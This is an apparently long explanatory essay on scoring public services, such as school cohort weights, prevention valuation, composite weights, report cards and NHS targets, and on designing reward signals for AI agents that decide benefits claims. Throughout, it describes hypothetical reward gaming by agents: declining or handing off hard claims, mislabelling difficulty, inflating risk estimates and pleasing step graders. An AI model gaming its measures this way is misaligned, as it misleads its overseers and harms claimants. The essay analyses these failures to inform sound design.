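Agent A looks far better on the raw figures, although agent B is more accurate on both kinds of claim. If the raw score were the reward and an agent could decline claims, it would learn to decline the complex ones. Requiring hospitals to publish surgeons' death rates raises a similar worry, that surgeons will turn away high-risk patients.

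The adjustment depends on accurate records. If the agent labels claims as simple or complex, it can lower the standard expected of it by calling simple claims complex. Someone else should therefore classify the claims before the agent sees them.

Softer measures, such as customer ratings, have the same problem. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues) points out that classroom observations and pupil surveys could also be biased by the kind of pupils a teacher has. Likewise, an agent that mostly gives people good news will get good ratings.

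Random assignment accounts for differences that nobody recorded. If a computer assigns claims at random, neither agent gets systematically easier ones. But people do not always stay where they are assigned. *Teacher-to-classroom assignment and student achievement* (2020) uses data from an American project that randomly assigned teachers to classes, and notes that some pupils changed classrooms afterwards. An AI agent can undo random assignment in much the same way, by passing difficult claims to an official and keeping the rest.

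Medical researchers handle this by counting all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever treatment they later received. Similarly, the office would count every claim the agent received, including those an official finished. It would also have to count the official's time against the agent, because otherwise the agent could score well by handing over every claim.

An office that assigns every claim at random also gives up the gains from sending claims to the agents likely to handle them best. The study of teachers and classrooms is about a similar gain, the one pupils would get if schools matched particular teachers with particular classes. The office could instead assign a tenth of claims at random, measure the agents on those, and send the rest wherever they are likely to be handled best. Random assignment between two agents shows only which is better, so the office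 would have to send some claims to neither to find out whether either does any good.

Unlike schools, developers can repeat the same case in training. They can give the agent one claim sixteen times and compare each attempt with the average of all sixteen. The claim's difficulty then cancels out because it is the same for every attempt. This works only with simulated or recorded claims, since an office decides a real claim once.

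### Which year taught the pupil?

A pupil's GCSE grades at 16 depend on many years of teaching, so the ONS has to decide how much credit each year should get. It uses a "cohort-split" model, which spreads the results of each cohort (pupils who sit the exams in the same year) back over the cohort's time at school. In 2025, the UK Statistics Authority recommended new weights for secondary schools.

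| School year | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reception to Year 5 (ages 4 to 10) | 2% each | 0% |
| Year 6 | 3% | 0% |
| Year 7 | 5% | 20% |
| Year 8 | 10% | 20% |
| Year 9 | 15% | 20% |
| Year 10 | 25% | 20% |
| Year 11 (ages 15 to 16) | 30% | 20% |

Removing the primary years makes sense, because the ONS already measures primary schools by their own tests. The equal split is less well supported. The Authority chose it after talking to the Department for Education, as a reasonable division without better evidence. Nobody had shown whether a Year 7 lesson contributes as much to a GCSE as a Year 11 lesson, or only a sixth as much, as the old weights implied.

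The pandemic exposed a flaw in both versions. Suppose pupils who sat their exams in 2021 did 10 per cent worse than usual. They were in Year 7 in the school year ending in 2017, so the model with equal weights assigns a fifth of the loss to each school year from 2017 to 2021. This means 60 per cent of the loss is assigned to the three school years that ended before the pandemic. The old weights would have assigned 45 per cent to those years, so the equal weights are worse on this point.

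The Authority therefore added an exception. For school years before the one ending in 2021, the model gives each affected year group the average performance of the same year group over the previous five years. Suppose a normal result is 100 and the actual result is 90. The model gives Years 7 to 10 their usual 20 points each and Year 11 the remaining 10, so the whole loss falls on Year 11. The model applies the same correction to the younger pupils who were at school that year and makes further corrections as each cohort takes its exams.

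This correction was possible because everyone knew when the pandemic began. If a poor maths teacher in Year 8 caused a cohort to do badly, the model would spread the effect evenly over five years and nobody would notice.

### Rewards that arrive late

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the same difficulty the credit assignment problem. An AI agent might take 40 steps to decide a benefits claim and misread a tenancy agreement at step 3. If a tribunal overturns the decision months later, the developers have to work out which of the 40 steps training should discourage.

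A common approach is to give every step the same share of the blame, much as the new cohort weights do with school years. Another, discounting, gives more blame to steps closer to the result, as the old weights did. If the blame shrinks by a tenth with each step back, step 3 gets about 2 per cent as much as step 40. Training would then mostly change how the agent writes its final letter, even though the letter was fine.

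Blaming every step equally can work with enough attempts. Harmless steps turn up in both good and bad decisions, so their credit and blame roughly cancel out, while the misreading turns up mainly in bad ones. But longer tasks need more attempts, and very few are possible when each result takes months to arrive.

Developers can save time by restarting the task in the middle. They might run the agent 20 times from just after the misreading and 20 times from a correct reading. If 4 of the first set and 16 of the second end in a sound decision, the misreading lowers the rate of sound decisions by 60 percentage points. This is a direct estimate of the counterfactual, which the ONS could never get for Year 8. But it relies on a simulated claimant and tribunal, and will be wrong wherever they behave unrealistically.

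Another shortcut is to have a grader score each step as the agent takes it. That gives a reward within seconds, but the agent learns to take steps that look right to the grader, whether or not the claimant gets the right amount. Developers can also keep the task short, as EDUARDO's did by rewarding single conversations, but then nothing that happens after the conversation affects the reward.

### Early signs of late results

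When an outcome comes late, most designers use an early indicator of it. In schools, one such indicator is year-end test scores. Chetty's results suggest that these help predict college attendance and earnings, but they are much less useful for other outcomes. In *The Effects of Teacher Quality on Adult Criminal Justice Contact*, Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021) linked North Carolina school records to arrest records and found that teachers' effects on test scores were related to their effects on college attendance, but not to their effects on later arrests.

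Measuring results a little later can help a good deal. *Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2021) replaced pupils' scores at the end of a teacher's year with the same pupils' scores in later years. Pupils whose teachers did well on this measure had substantially better long-term outcomes, and in simulations, policies based on it were twice as effective as those based on ordinary value-added. One likely reason is that cramming raises this year's score but has little effect on next year's.

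The delay makes attribution harder, because next year's teacher also affects next year's score. Testing a pupil a month after an AI tutor's lesson would reveal what she had forgotten within days, but by then she would also have had a month of school. Randomly assigning pupils to tutors would stop differences in schooling from favouring one tutor over another, although those differences would still add noise to the scores.

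A sensible compromise is to train on the early indicator and keep checking it against the late outcome. A benefits office could reward an agent for decisions that a reviewer judges correct the same day, then check whether claimants come back with the same problem within three months. If the daily scores rise but the number of returning claimants does not fall, the indicator no longer tracks the outcome.

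### Paying for something that does not happen

Preventive services are the hardest to credit with results, because success means that nothing happens. Fire prevention lowers a count of fires put out, and HFMA's *Measuring productivity and the impact of prevention* points out that better public health can similarly make hospitals look less productive. On the York measure, NHS productivity fell by more than 24 per cent between 2019/20 and 2020/21, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations as a precaution against Covid-19. The measure did not count the infections prevented.

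Cost weights make this worse, since prevention is often cheap. The UK Statistics Authority commissioned a report on the problem from the economist Martin Weale, and then proposed valuing a preventive service by the cost it avoids:

value of service A = (reduction in the probability of needing service B) × (cost of service B)

Suppose 1,000 smokers take a course that costs £300 per person, and 70 of them later need a £20,000 cancer operation, instead of the 100 who would have needed one without the course. The probability of an operation falls by 3 percentage points, so each course is worth 0.03 × £20,000 = £600.

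| | No course | Course valued at cost | Course valued at avoided cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | £0 | £0.3m | £0.6m |
| Operations | £2.0m | £1.4m | £1.4m |
| Measured output | £2.0m | £1.7m | £2.0m |
| Spending | £2.0m | £1.7m | £1.7m |

With ordinary cost weights, output falls as fast as spending, so productivity does not change. With the proposed weights, output holds steady and productivity rises by 18 per cent. The proposed weights still leave out the main benefit, which is that 30 people did not get cancer. Weale argued that statisticians could add the gain in QALYs, but the Authority preferred to start with costs, partly because people's health also improves for reasons unrelated to the health service.

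The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The Authority would discount future costs. If the operations are 20 years away, a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year cuts the value of each course from £600 to about £300, which is no more than the course cost to run.

The course also has to cause the reduction in probability. If people who take the course are half as likely to need surgery as other smokers, a simple comparison gives a reduction of 5 percentage points and a value of £1,000. But people who sign up for such a course want to stop smoking, and some would have managed without it. Weale thinks a sound evaluation, one that has dealt with cause and effect, settles the question of attribution. The Authority agreed in principle but did not know how many such evaluations exist. It also feared that adjusting the figures for diabetes programmes alone would draw money away from other illnesses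 and towards diabetes. So far the formula is only a recommendation, and the ONS has yet to select the services it would apply to.

An AI agent that worked to prevent homelessness could have a reward of the same form, with the cost of emergency housing as the cost of service B. If the agent estimates each tenant's probability of eviction, it will get the most reward by rating everyone as high-risk, since it will then be credited whenever a tenant keeps their home. A fixed risk score from old records would stop that, but the agent could still choose tenants whose risk the score overstates. The council would do better to draw up a list of eligible tenants, let the agent contact a random half of them first, and reward it for the difference in evictions between the two halves.

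## How are several goals combined into one score?

A council wants its housing service to prevent evictions, but also to keep costs down and treat tenants fairly. Most public services have several goals, and separate results for each do not show whether the service as a whole is getting better.

The UK Statistics Authority calls policing the classic example of a service with several goals. Police prevent and solve crimes, manage crowds, search for missing people and work against terrorism. Schools help pupils gain qualifications and prepare them to be members of society. A carer who visits an old man at home has to keep him safe while letting him run his own life. These two goals can conflict, because staying in his chair makes him less likely to fall but limits what he can do.

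If a service improves on every goal, nobody needs weights to see that it has improved. But if a police force solves more burglaries and finds fewer missing people, somebody has to decide how much each change matters. The usual method is a weighted sum,

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where each g is the result for one goal and each w is its weight. Giving every goal the same weight doesn't avoid the decision, since it treats a one-point change in any of them as equally important.

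### The case for and against costs

Statisticians usually take their weights from costs, as in the cost-weighted activity index. The UK Statistics Authority defends this mainly on practical grounds, because cost figures are usually available and statisticians can use the same kind of weight for surgery and for schooling. It quotes Atkinson, who in 2005 called cost weights "the only feasible approach" for the time being.

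Costs also arguably reveal something about value, since a government that spends £100 on a service presumably thinks it is worth at least £100. But this is the provider's opinion, not the citizen's, and the true value may be far higher. If a police force spends £5,000 each on policing a football match and finding a missing child, cost weights treat the two as equally valuable, and few people would agree.

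Costs can also differ when the value is the same, so the ONS now gives overnight and day-case knee operations a shared weight.

The Authority would replace cost weights only where strong evidence shows that another measure is closer to value, and only after a trial in experimental statistics. So far it has found workable alternatives for two services, benefits administration and tax collection. In benefits administration, payments now serve as weights for Universal Credit. For tax collection, it proposed an adjustment for the revenue collected. That adjustment needs an upper limit, because the government decides how much tax it wants, and a tax office does not do better by collecting more. A plain weighted sum has no such limit, so it rises with every extra pound collected.

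### Five other sources of weights

For combining measures of quality, the UK Statistics Authority recommends weights that reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible. It lists five possible sources.

Prices are the most familiar way to weight different goals, but public services don't have them. A statistician could use the prices of private schools or clinics instead, though those mostly reflect the preferences of people who can afford private services.

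Weights can also come from how much time people spend on each activity. If they spend two hours a week on one and one hour on another, the first gets twice the weight, which assumes that every hour is equally valuable. This might work for parks and libraries, but it would make no sense for an emergency phone line, where a two-minute call can save a life and an hour spent on hold means the service has failed.

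Votes and surveys let people say directly how goals should be weighted, and they can also test weights that officials have already chosen. NICE, the body that recommends treatments for NHS funding, gives extra weight to health gains for patients with severe diseases, but it has explained little about how it set the severity thresholds. The Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* surveyed a representative sample of the public and found that people wanted to give priority at a substantially lower level of severity than NICE does. Survey answers can depend on how researchers describe the choice, however, and respondents don't have to turn away real patients.

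Laws and regulations are a more indirect guide. Elected politicians are responsible for them, so a statistician can treat the priorities in them as a rough record of what society wants.

The last source is the well-being year, or WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. If a visiting scheme raises a lonely person's score from 5 to 6 for a year, it produces one WELLBY. Debt advice that raises someone's score by half a point for six months produces a quarter of one, so the visits get four times the weight. It is hard to show that the service caused the change. Life satisfaction also misses some wrongs. If an office wrongly refuses a woman £20, she may be no less satisfied with her life, even though she was legally entitled to the money.

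These sources could easily give different weights, so whoever picks the source has already influenced the result.

### Weights in use

ONS (2017) combined three measures of quality for prisons in England and Wales. Re-offending got 29.2 per cent of the weight, safety inside prison 37.5 per cent, and preventing escapes 33.3 per cent. The weights came from the prison reporting system for 2015/16. The UK Statistics Authority defends them, arguing that they followed the priorities of an inspection regime set by elected ministers and that the ONS had no better evidence of society's preferences.

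With these weights, if all three indices start at 100, a 13 per cent rise in the re-offending index makes up for a 10 per cent fall in the safety index. The people who drew up the inspection priorities were deciding how to judge prisons, and they probably never meant to set how much violence a fall in re-offending could excuse.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the measure. The ONS tried two measures of prison escapes, both with a weight of one-third in overall prison quality. Suppose a country has 80,000 prisoners, and the number of escapes rises from two to four. The first measure was the inverse of the escape rate, which would halve, so overall quality would fall by 17 per cent. The ONS then switched to measuring how far escapes were below an old government target of 0.05 per cent of prisoners, which here would be 40. That margin would shrink only from 38 to 36, so overall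 quality would fall by less than 2 per cent.

Each of the three measures can contain further weights. For safety, the ONS based the weights on the cost to society of accidents at work, so a serious assault counted the same as a workplace injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week. For re-offending, it gave one sexual offence the weight of about 18 thefts. It had no severity figure for the least serious crimes, so it gave them an arbitrary weight.

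The UK Statistics Authority based its recommended weights for criminal courts on the five purposes of sentencing in the Criminal Justice Act 2003: punishing offenders, reducing crime, reforming offenders, protecting the public, and having offenders make amends to their victims. The Authority decided that two of these concern re-offending and associated the other three with how quickly courts finish cases. It therefore recommended weights of 40 per cent for re-offending and 60 per cent for speed, instead of 50 per cent each.

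This weighting is less objective than it looks, because it depends on how the Act's drafters divided up their list of purposes. If they had made deterrence a separate purpose, re-offending would have got half the weight. Protecting the public could just as well count towards re-offending, which would reverse the two weights.

Neither measure shows whether courts convict the right people. The ONS considered counting successful appeals but decided against it for two reasons. Some of those appeals concern the sentence and not the verdict, and if only wrongful convictions counted, courts could look better by letting more guilty people go. A court that convicted innocent people quickly could therefore score well, especially since innocent people are presumably less likely to offend afterwards.

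In education, the UK Statistics Authority needed a weight for pupils' well-being alongside their exam results. It used the share of planned school funding in England meant for deprived pupils, which gives well-being a weight of roughly 9 per cent. It chose this share because it could not isolate spending on well-being itself, and it reasoned that reducing deprivation makes pupils happier. But if the government increased that share, well-being would get more weight even if nobody cared about it more than before.

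The Authority also thought the weight should be small because well-being is a step towards the main goal, attainment. If well-being mattered only for that reason, it should have no weight, since exam results already count. The Authority applied similar reasoning to courts, where it rejected a separate measure of the case backlog. Backlogs and delays tend to rise together, so counting both would penalise the same problem twice.

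### An algorithm that used cost to stand for need

A poor weight in national statistics distorts a growth rate, but in a system that makes decisions it can determine who gets help. The best-known example comes from American programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places on these programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients.

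*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial system at a large academic hospital. The system used patients' insurance claims to predict the cost of their care in the following year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of health need. The data did not include race. The system automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

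The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But cost is a biased measure of need. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Earlier research suggests several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

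To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same patients' records, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
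|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended training the model to predict any of the three outcomes, and a model trained on one predicted the other two reasonably well. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high under one choice as under another.

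Doctors made the final decisions on most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new score reduced their measure of bias, the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758.

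These figures describe one algorithm about a decade ago and aren't evidence about the systems hospitals use now, but researchers still use the case to study the general problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses it to examine how the choice of risk factors affects which patients an algorithm selects. More data can make a cost prediction more accurate but the selection worse if the extra data mainly show who can easily see a doctor.

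*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could pick out the least biased of the three outcomes from a sample of 1,024 patients. That makes checking easier, but only where somebody has already collected a better measure than cost. Without such checks, doctors are unlikely to notice the bias. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that clinicians see one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a system treats a whole population.

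### Weighted sums, minimum standards and hard constraints

The designer of an AI agent can combine goals in three main ways. The simplest is a weighted sum. The second is to set a minimum standard for each goal, such as a maximum error rate, and reward the agent for other things only if it meets those standards. The pass-or-fail gates for AI tutors worked much like this. The third is a hard constraint, which rules out an action in every case. For example, the software could block the agent from refusing a claim until an officer has approved the refusal.

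Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and is choosing between two versions of an agent. The office gives each version one point for every claim decided on the same day and deducts five for every wrongful refusal, where the agent turns down someone entitled to the money.

| | Careful version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided the same day | 700 | 950 |
| Wrongful refusals | 10 | 40 |
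| Weighted score | 650 | 750 |
| Meets a limit of 10 wrongful refusals | Yes | No |

The fast version gets the higher weighted score because its 250 extra same-day decisions add 250 points, while its 30 extra wrongful refusals subtract only 150. The weights imply that five quick decisions make up for leaving one family without money, even if nobody in the office has ever said so.

Raising the penalty to 10 points would put the careful version ahead, by 600 to 550. But a third version that decided 980 claims the same day, with 35 wrongful refusals, would score highest, at 630. Training tends to produce such trade-offs, and the designer cannot know in advance which ones. If the office instead sets a limit of 10 wrongful refusals and rewards speed only within it, both faster versions fail.

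The weighted sum is still defensible. A family can also lose its home when its payment arrives late, and under a limit of ten, the tenth wrongful refusal carries no penalty while the eleventh is unacceptable. An agent that makes ten has no reason to get down to five. The office could fix that by keeping a penalty for each wrongful refusal as well as the limit.

A limit also works only if the office can count what it limits. Counting successful appeals would work poorly, because the agent could meet the limit by refusing people who are unlikely to appeal. Officers could recheck a random sample instead, but a sample can give the wrong result by chance. If they recheck 100 claims and allow at most one wrongful refusal, the fast version will pass about 9 per cent of the time, and the careful version will fail about 26 per cent of the time.

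A hard constraint on one kind of error can lead an agent to make more of another. If an officer must sign off on every refusal, refusing a claim takes longer than approving it, so an agent rewarded for speed would do better by approving doubtful claims. The office would then need a limit on wrongful approvals too.

### Fairness and procedure

Even the careful version could be unfair. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants need an interpreter, and 8 of the 10 people wrongly refused are among them. The agent still meets the limit, but it wrongly refuses 8 per cent of claimants who need an interpreter, compared with 0.2 per cent of everyone else.

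*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to define fairness. One requires equal performance for different groups, which may suit sorting job applications. The other requires an acceptable standard for every group, which may suit medical diagnosis. The benefits office could achieve equality by wrongly refusing 72 of the other 900 claimants, which would help nobody. Limiting wrongful refusals to 1 per cent of each group would prevent that, but smaller differences between groups could remain.

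Procedure matters as well. If an agent refuses a claim, the claimant should learn why, have a chance to reply, and be able to appeal to a person. These steps help correct mistakes, but they matter even when the decision is right, because claimants can't go to another benefits office. A weighted sum would let the office withhold reasons if that sped up decisions enough, so these rights fit better as hard constraints.

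Combining goals is also difficult in official statistics. The ONS accepted that courts must balance speed against fair treatment and time to prepare a case, but its measure includes only speed.

Developers rarely test agents for these things. Rystrøm and colleagues set criteria for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that could help a public body decide whether to use an agent. Under these criteria, the tasks should be realistic, relevant to the public sector, and linked so that later steps depend on earlier ones, and the results should include cost and fairness as well as accuracy. The researchers then used a language model to check more than 1,300 papers against the criteria.

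No benchmark met them all. About 21 per cent of the papers reported cost and 1.9 per cent reported fairness, but only one reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested linked tasks specific to the public sector, in fields such as courts, logistics and security.

The model's judgements agreed poorly with those of human experts on whether tasks were properly linked. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that correcting the model's errors would not make any failing benchmark pass, because the experts were generally stricter. But the experts were more lenient about relevance to the public sector. They classed 23.5 per cent of the papers used to check the model as relevant, while the model classed only 15.2 per cent. The main finding is still fairly secure, because the model's judgements agreed well with the experts' on cost and fairness, and almost no paper reported both.

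Even a benchmark that met every criterion might reveal little about procedure. An agent could complete all the linked steps accurately, at low cost and equally well for every group, and still give claimants no reasons for its decisions.

### Who should choose the weights?

Elected bodies have the strongest claim to rank the goals, since public offices exist to carry out the laws those bodies pass. But laws rarely rank their goals, and governments change. The UK Statistics Authority has relied on two sensible but conflicting reasons in choosing whose priorities to use. It accepted ministers' priorities for prisons because ministers are elected, but for courts it chose a statute because it wanted values that would outlast the current government's policies.

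Users know which failures hurt most. A claimant can explain what a month without money does to a family, which an official may never have experienced. But users do not bear the whole cost of the service, and a survey of people who receive benefits would miss those the agent wrongly turned away.

Professionals often understand the consequences better than either group. The doctors who wrote the HealthBench criteria know which omissions can kill a patient. But they may overvalue what their own profession does well, and patients might give more weight to a clear explanation.

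Developers choose the weights if nobody else does. They have no public mandate, but they can see how an agent responds to a set of weights, and a parliament will not debate every number in a reward signal. Their technical choices can matter more than the judgement of the people who use the system. In the American case, changing what the algorithm predicted would have altered the mix of patients far more than the doctors' decisions did.

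Elected bodies could reasonably set the rights and limits, and the office could choose the weights within them after consulting users and staff. The developer would then have to state in ordinary words which trade-offs the score allows, for example that five same-day decisions make up for one wrongful refusal. This would let councillors and claimants object to the trade-offs, which few of them could do from the reward function alone.

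## What happened when public service measures became targets?

Once officials agree on how to score a service, they usually want to publish the score, tie money to it, or dismiss managers who fall short. Two warnings from the 1970s about using scores this way are now called laws.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had noticed that statistical relationships involving the money supply were breaking down, especially those involving the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that such a relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reprints his recollection that he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line.

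The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, because a regularity can weaken under pressure and still be useful.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than election results, even though the city had elaborate safeguards against voting fraud and few against a false census. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

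Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. Neither law predicts how large the damage will be, or whether a service might improve even as the measure becomes less reliable. Researchers have since studied both questions, most thoroughly in hospitals.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the health department gave every NHS organisation in England a rating of zero to three stars. The rating summarised performance against about 50 kinds of targets, and a few, mainly about waiting times, counted most. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared the reported results with other evidence.

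| Target | Reported result | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave the accident and emergency department (A&E) within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | In 2004/05, the official share within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported it |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999/2000, but the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002/03 | A third of services had "corrected" some times to less than eight minutes |
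| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 hospital organisations |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only when it began to count towards the star ratings. This suggests that the threat of a poor rating mattered more than the target itself.

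Some responses to the targets did patients no good. Hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and a voter complained to Tony Blair, then prime minister, that some doctors would therefore not book appointments further ahead.

In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision as a result over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

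Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) got closer to an answer by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had the same health policy until 1999. Scotland then kept a maximum wait for planned treatment but did not publish hospitals' results or punish managers who failed to meet it.

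The method, called difference-in-differences, calculates

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

By this measure, the English targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

Much of the difference comes from Scotland. Allowing for a trend common to both countries, the average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and fell by less than one in England. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would have risen without targets. This is plausible, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where the main difference after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets.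 It also found that the English regime reduced waits.

Propper and colleagues then looked for harm. Hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients. They did not treat fewer emergencies and, as far as the researchers could tell from the data, did not move urgent cases down the queue. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent.

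Propper and colleagues found that hospitals under more pressure took more people off the waiting list. For each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the target, hospitals suspended about 2 per cent more patients from the list and removed 2.7 per cent more altogether. The researchers think this was probably better list management, or too rare to affect health overall. But their health measures cover only treated patients, so they would not include anyone who came off the list and never got an operation.

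These findings are consistent with the story of the eye clinic, because national death rates would not reveal that 25 people had lost their sight. A target can help most patients and still badly harm a few whose care it doesn't measure.

The four-hour target is an even clearer example of a measure that brought both benefit and distortion. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) studied English emergency visits from April 2011 to March 2013. At the time, a hospital that missed the target for the week had to pay about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average visit.

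The records show a large spike in patient departures at four hours. Gruber and colleagues compared this pattern with an estimate of what it would have been without the target. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14 per cent within 30 days and by 3 per cent within a year.

Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital wards. The extra patients received very little treatment there, so doctors seem to have admitted them mainly to end their measured wait. These admissions raised the government's inpatient payments by about 5 per cent. Deaths fell most among the groups whose waits fell most, regardless of how their admissions changed, which suggests that faster care saved the lives. The study assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were otherwise like the rest. Their recorded characteristics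 support this, but they may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons who examined patients could see risks that weren't in the data, and could still lower their published rates by turning away the sickest.

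Early research found that New York's report cards had led to dramatic improvements. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) objected in *Is More Information Better?* that this research had covered only patients who got the operation. They instead followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one.

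The share of these patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points relative to other states, from a base of 13.1 per cent. The whole increase was among the healthier patients, those who had not been in hospital the year before, and they did slightly better as a result.

The sicker patients did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and they had more second heart attacks. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Spending rose for both groups.

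When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had surgery, they also found that report cards seemed to reduce deaths. Including the people whom surgeons avoided reverses that conclusion, at least for sicker patients.

Surgeons' accounts fit this explanation. In one survey, 63 per cent said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better at treating them. The data end in 1994, too soon to show whether bad publicity eventually led surgeons or hospitals to improve, and Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run.

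### The dispute over readmissions

In 2010 the American government announced fines for hospitals where too many patients came back within 30 days, and began imposing them in October 2012. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia in patients insured by Medicare, the public scheme for older people. A return to hospital can be a sign of poor care, but some patients need to return, and a hospital can avoid the fine by not admitting them.

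Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, examined about nine million hospital stays from 2006 to 2014. Among heart failure patients, readmissions fell from 23.0 to 21.4 per cent, while deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital rose from 7.4 to 9.2 per cent. But the rise in deaths began in 2007, well before the program was announced, and heart failure patients were becoming more seriously ill.

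Khera and colleagues found no significant change in how fast the death rate was rising, either at the announcement or at the first fines, and concluded that there was no evidence of harm. After adjustment for patients' health, the rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010 between the announcement and the first fines, and 0.006 after that.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) linked the programme to more deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rise after the programme's announcement as 0.22 per cent.

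The two studies' results may be closer than they seem. In Khera's figures for heart failure, the extra 0.006 points a month would add up to about 0.18 points over the 30 months before fines began. The studies seem to differ mainly on whether an increase of that size could be due to chance.

The in-hospital death rate for heart failure fell over the same period, from 4.3 to 3.5 per cent, so part of the increase in deaths after discharge may reflect patients dying at home rather than in hospital. MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* reports that Wadhera's team found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, which include deaths both in hospital and after discharge.

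*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta 2021) compares hospitals that faced different penalties. It attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties and finds that they also reduced deaths from heart attacks. Better care explains about half of the effect on readmissions. An earlier version of the paper discusses one other mechanism, a change in which patients hospitals admitted.

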